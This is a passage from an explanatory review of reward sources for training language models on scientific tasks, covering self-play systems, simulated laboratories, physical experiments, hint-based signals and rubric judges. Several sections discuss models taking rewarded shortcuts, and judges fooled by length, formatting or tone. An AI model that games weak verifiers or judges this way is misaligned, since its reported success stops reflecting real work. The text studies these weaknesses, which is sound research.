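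In the causal family, some questions ask for the combined effect of changing two variables. The model can intervene on the variables or estimate the effect from passive observations alone. It relied on observations in 5 of 23 such attempts before training and in 19 of 24 afterwards. Passive estimates are right only 7% to 16% of the time, well under the 35% limit for shortcuts. But the model's success rate in this family was 11% before training, so the shortcut was rewarded about as often as its other methods. The limit therefore guards against shortcuts better in a strong model than in a weak one. The beta-carotene trials showed that human researchers had made the same mistake of inferring an effect from passive observations.

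Most of these worlds are easy for newer models. In a small trial, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 71 of 84 problems from the harder levels, and the reasoning script solved 79. Sol did worst on projects with eight linked stages, completing 8 of 14 while the script completed 13. In these projects, older results disappear from view and the model must decide what to write down. In trials of even longer projects, Sol usually failed because it hadn't recorded a value it needed later.

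### Self-play in a simulated world

SciDisco and Openhagen Worlds give the model problems to solve. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, train a proposer as well, and one of their settings is ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of elementary-school science. A proposer that writes a task without exploring may ask for something impossible. In Explorer-Zero, the proposer therefore has to carry out its own task:

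1. The proposer explores the simulation and announces a task.
2. It performs the task and marks useful intermediate results along the way. The system saves the state of the simulated world at each of these points and at the end.
3. The solver starts from the same initial state and sees only the description of the task.
4. If the solver's final state matches the proposer's, it earns 1. Otherwise it earns the share of intermediate states that it reached.

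The proposer receives the highest reward for tasks that the solver completes about half the time, as in R-Zero. It receives extra rewards for marking intermediate results and for using varied actions.

Partial credit matters most when the solver nearly always fails. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, eight attempts will all fail 85% of the time, and rewarding only success then provides no training signal. Suppose the reward also counts intermediate steps, and half of the failed attempts complete none, 30% complete one and 20% complete two. Eight failed attempts will all earn the same reward only 0.4% of the time, so GRPO almost always has a difference in reward to learn from.

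The table shows the success of a four-billion-parameter model on ScienceWorld's own test tasks, in percent.

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0 |
| Proposer writes tasks without exploring | 4.8 |
| Proposer explores and performs the task | 24.7 |
| The same, with intermediate steps | 42.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on human-written tasks | 49.6 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 63.3 |

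The version without exploration also treated the solver's most common final state as correct, so it lacked both realistic tasks and a reliable check. With both, self-play came within seven points of training on human-written tasks, and combining the two worked best.

This is the clearest success for self-play in a scientific setting, but the reward measures whether the world reaches a certain state. A solver can earn it by following a procedure without learning why the procedure works. The proposer also performs every task before setting it, so the solver never faces an unanswered question.

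### Exact answers outside code and mathematics

Some practical subjects have programs that compute exact answers. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies self-play to planning problems, such as how much of each product a factory should make with limited labour and materials. One model both proposes and solves the problems. As proposer, it writes a description of a problem, restates it as equations and inequalities, and writes code to solve it. Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, then finds the best possible value. As solver, the model gets only the description and has to reconstruct the equations and write its own code. It receives full reward if its results fall within 1% of Gurobi's.

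Jiang and colleagues report that this matches leading methods trained on 10,000 to 200,000 curated examples. The remaining weakness is that the equations may not match the description, just as a correct proof may prove the wrong statement. If the proposer describes a limit on timber but leaves it out of the equations, Gurobi will give the exact answer to a different problem, and a solver that reads the description correctly will lose reward.

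*GeoX* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method for satellite and aerial photographs. The proposer writes short programs that count objects, measure areas or compare distances, and the solver has to work out the missing input, output or program, as in Absolute Zero. The programs can access the photograph only through a segmenter, an image model that marks which pixels belong to a building or a ship, and its output counts as the truth. If a harbour holds nine ships but the segmenter finds seven, a solver receives a reward of 0.71 for the correct answer, nine, and 1 for answering seven.

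Training raised the average score on three benchmarks by 5.5 points for the base model LLaVA and 1.9 points for Qwen. More than half of LLaVA's gain came from one type of question, about areas, on which its accuracy rose from 2.7% to 40.3%. In GeoX, Python does the arithmetic without error, but the verdict still depends partly on a model's judgment at the first step.

### From a built world to the real one

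A skill learned in one simulated environment doesn't always carry over, even to a similar one. In a separate experiment, Lorup trained the nine-billion-parameter model on simulated laboratory work. Each problem presents a claim about a treatment, the data behind it and a budget for repeating the experiment. The model has to find the right unit of analysis (the cage, for instance, if whole cages of animals were treated), exclude only measurements with a documented fault, run a replication and decide whether the claim stands. It earns a reward only if every part is acceptable.

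After 16 training updates, success on new problems of this type rose from 22.1% to 72.1%. Success on a second type, in which the model must decide whether two ways of measuring patient samples are interchangeable, went from 14.1% to 12.5%. In both types, the model uses statistical software to analyse experimental data, and a program checks its decisions. When a third of the training problems came from the second type, success on that type reached 32.8%, but success on the first fell to 58.3%. These figures, each from a single training run, suggest that the model learned particular procedures more than a general ability to judge evidence.

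A more basic difference from the real world is that a simulator can reward only the facts and laws its builders put into it. If nutritionists had built one in 1985, they might well have given beta-carotene a protective effect, and a model trained in it would have been rewarded for the wrong answer. The builders also make sure that each problem has an answer. Lorup's worlds exclude problems that the permitted experiments can't settle, and they show the model the complete scoring rule. Researchers usually have to find out for themselves whether a question is answerable and what would count as an answer.

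*Apodex Discovery* reduces this difference by taking its tasks from real problems. It collected 423 problems from many industries and selected 20 for its first benchmark, TRACES. In some tasks, the outcomes are already known but hidden from the system. In others, the system makes predictions that the benchmark will score as new evidence appears. One set concerns the protein shells of viruses that carry gene therapies. The system must predict which altered shells will work and which tissues they will reach. Laboratory measurements of the shells stand in for their eventual benefit to patients.

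The benchmark also scores how a system worked, separately from whether it succeeded. A blind review of the recorded steps covers six abilities, including weighing alternative explanations, supporting claims with evidence and stating where a conclusion stops applying. The system can then receive a note that identifies its weak steps but leaves out the hidden answer, and try again. In tasks on finding new uses for existing drugs, access to biomedical tools and data raised GPT-5.5's prediction score by 2.5 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 7.6.

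These results come from testing, not training, but the hidden outcomes could also serve as rewards. Checking a model's answers against them would be quick because the laboratory work is already finished. However, the model may have read about a known outcome in its training data, and existing records can't be used to evaluate a new virus shell that nobody has made. Asking for predictions about future results avoids the first problem, but checking them requires waiting for those results.

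### Results from physical laboratories

A laboratory can test new proposals even when nobody knows the answers in advance. *Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) describes GALILEO, a system that designs peptides (short chains of amino acids) as possible medicines. It chooses a biological target and proposes peptides. Robots make and test them, and people run separate tests by hand. The results then change the choice of target, the explanation of how a peptide works and the next designs.

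Over five rounds, GALILEO's results led to a general design rule, which Yang and colleagues call the "Amphiphilic Balance Grammar". The separate hand-run tests are a useful safeguard because they are less likely to repeat the robots' errors than a second run of the same test. For example, the glow of the compound described earlier shouldn't affect a test that measures something other than light.

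Yang and colleagues describe GALILEO as revising its hypotheses, plans and design rules after physical experiments. Training a language model on laboratory results would instead use each result as a reward that changes the model's weights. GALILEO therefore doesn't show how many results such training would need, how long it would take or how much a model would gain. It also doesn't show that the approach has failed, and other groups may have tried it.

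Training in Lorup's simulated laboratory took 16 updates of 192 attempts each, or 3,072 attempts in total, which gives a rough idea of how many verdicts are involved. The imaginary laboratory described earlier could test 300 compounds every four days. If one test were enough to judge each attempt, that laboratory could supply the verdicts for one update in four days and for all 16 in about two months. The earlier estimate of 19 years assumed 1,000 updates with 512 verdicts each.

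Two months is optimistic, because real results are noisy and one replication may need dozens of animals. Lorup's model also succeeded on about a fifth of the problems before this training. If only 1% of a model's proposals worked, most groups of eight attempts would contain no success to learn from. Still, the calculation suggests that training a model on fast laboratory tests may be feasible for a narrow task, although clinical trials would be far too slow.

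### Hints and trained judges

A cheaper approach is to look for a signal inside the model. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, use two models, a proposer and a generator (the solver, in this case, of open-ended tasks). The proposer writes a question $q$ and a hint $h$. The generator first answers without the hint, producing an answer $a$ with $T$ tokens. The system then measures how much less probable that answer becomes once the generator sees the hint:

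$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\Big]$$

If $\delta$ is 0.4, the hint makes each token about a third less probable on average, since $e^{-0.4}$ is about 0.67. If a hint only repeats information the model already has, $\delta$ is near zero. The proposer's reward is $\delta$ minus penalties for long hints and repetitive questions.

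The generator then answers the question again with the hint, and DPO trains it to prefer the hinted answer to the unhinted one. Although the proposer is rewarded for large shifts, the generator trains only on pairs in the lower half of the $\delta$ scores, because answers that differ too much can make training unstable.

Huang and colleagues report gains of 3.74 points on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and 5.21 points on the 2025 AIME. The AIME has only 30 questions, so the second gain amounts to between one and two questions. G-Zero needs no answer key or judge, but $\delta$ measures only how far a hint changes an answer, not whether the hint improves it. Suppose that in 1985 a model had answered a question about beta-carotene cautiously, and had then been given the hint that leading epidemiologists expected it to prevent cancer. The hint would have made the cautious answer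 less probable, and training would then have taught the model to prefer the confident one. Huang and colleagues' mathematical guarantee is likewise useful only if the hinted answers are better most of the time.

J-Zero, the system of Chu and colleagues described earlier, trains a judge on pairs of answers and presumes which is better from how each was made. If the judge gives the presumed better answer a score of $s^+$ and the other $s^-$, training reduces

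$$-\log \sigma(s^+ - s^-)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. This penalty is 0.13 if the judge already puts the presumed better answer two points ahead and 2.13 if it puts it two points behind. A wrong presumption therefore has the largest effect exactly when the judge was confidently right.

Chu and colleagues report that J-Zero beat its competitors by an average of 4.2 points on 11 benchmarks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on three without such answers. J-Zero kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the competing methods, R-Zero and G-Zero, got worse after two rounds. This is good evidence that a judge should change along with the solver. But Chu and colleagues define quality in open-ended tasks by what people prefer, and people can prefer a false explanation. If the solver and the proposer make the same factual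 error, both answers in a pair will contain it, and the judge will learn only which answer states the error better.

### What rubrics can and cannot check

A rubric is a list of criteria for marking an answer. A judge might use one to check whether a research proposal names a control group, justifies its sample size and states which result would count against the hypothesis, rather than choosing the better of two proposals. The share of criteria met can serve as a reward. In self-play, the model would also have to write the criteria, much as Sci-CoE's verifier writes its strategies, and it could drift towards criteria that are easy to meet.

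Yu and colleagues tested whether rubrics make judges harder to fool. They took 150 items from the RubricBench benchmark and sorted them by the feature that could mislead a judge, with 50 each for length, formatting and tone. The table shows how often each judge preferred the right answer, first without a rubric and then with one. Choosing at random between two answers would score 0.50.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Tone | Average |
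|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.28 → 0.74 | 0.50 → 0.82 | 0.36 → 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.24 → 0.66 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.48 → 0.74 | 0.37 → 0.64 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.62 → 0.78 | 0.50 → 0.76 | 0.50 → 0.70 | 0.54 → 0.75 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.58 → 0.82 | 0.50 → 0.78 | 0.48 → 0.80 | 0.52 → 0.80 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.56 → 0.76 | 0.46 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.94 | 0.50 → 0.84 |
| RM-R1 (reward model) | 0.58 → 0.78 | 0.34 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.66 | 0.47 → 0.65 |

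Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.36, picking the better answer on about 54 of 150 items. Random guessing would average 75, so the score is too low to be bad luck. A model that trained on its verdicts on these items would have learned to write worse answers. With a rubric, it picked the better answer about 75% of the time. Rubrics helped all nine judges in the test, though even the best still chose wrongly on 16% of the items. The items were selected to be misleading, so these judges should do better on ordinary answers.

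In this test, the answers contain most of the evidence needed to choose correctly, so a judge that ignores length and formatting can read both and find the better one. Reading the answers usually can't settle whether a new scientific claim is true. Imagine two proposals from 1985, equally long and well written, one predicting that beta-carotene will prevent lung cancer in smokers and the other that it will cause more cases. The first could cite many studies and a plausible mechanism, so it would probably have met more of any sensible set of criteria. A rubric could include the criterion "the prediction is correct", but nobody could have marked it before 1994.

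Rubrics can still improve the parts of research that a grader can judge from the written paper. The AI-written papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied drew negative conclusions from experiments too small to support them, and a criterion about sample size could have identified this flaw. Rewarding a model for meeting such criteria would teach it to design better tests, but not to predict which hypothesis they will support. Yu and colleagues regard designing a meaningful reward for novelty, scientific impact or reproducibility as an unsolved problem.

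### Cost, reliability and closeness to discovery

The cheapest verdicts come from the settings that are furthest from open research.

| Source of reward | Cost of a verdict | How far to trust it | Closeness to real discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated worlds and exact programs | Computer time | Very reliable within the world, but only as accurate as the world | Low, because the builders already know the rules |
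| Real data with hidden answers | Computer time, once people have collected the data | Depends on the reference analysis or recorded outcome | Moderate, because the data are real but somebody has chosen the question |
| Physical experiments | Days to years, plus materials | Noisy, but able to contradict everyone's expectations | High |
| Hints and trained judges | Computer time | Weak evidence of truth, because they measure change or preference | Low, although they can handle any question |
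| Rubrics | Computer time, plus the work of writing the criteria | Good for visible faults, poor for unknown facts | Moderate for planning research, low for judging its conclusions |

The largest gains also came from the more reliable training signals. Explorer-Zero's 36-point rise and the 50-point rise in Lorup's simulated laboratory both relied on programs that had access to the right answer. The comparison is rough, because the tasks and starting scores differ and gains on broad tests tend to be smaller.

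The sources can also be combined. A laboratory too slow to reward every answer could still measure how good a faster judge is. Suppose the laboratory tests 100 claims and half prove true, and the judge had accepted 35 of the true ones and 15 of the false ones. The judge's $J$ is then 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, with a standard error of about 0.09, so its verdicts almost certainly carry some information. In the experiments with code and mathematics, similarly small amounts of outside evidence were enough to adjust ZeroCoder's selection rule and to find a good stopping point for training on votes.

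Finding 50 true claims to test may be the hardest part, since most new hypotheses are wrong. The measurement would also go out of date, because training pushes the model towards whatever the judge accepts, so a growing share of the model's false claims will be ones the judge wrongly accepts. The laboratory would therefore have to keep testing new claims for as long as training continued.
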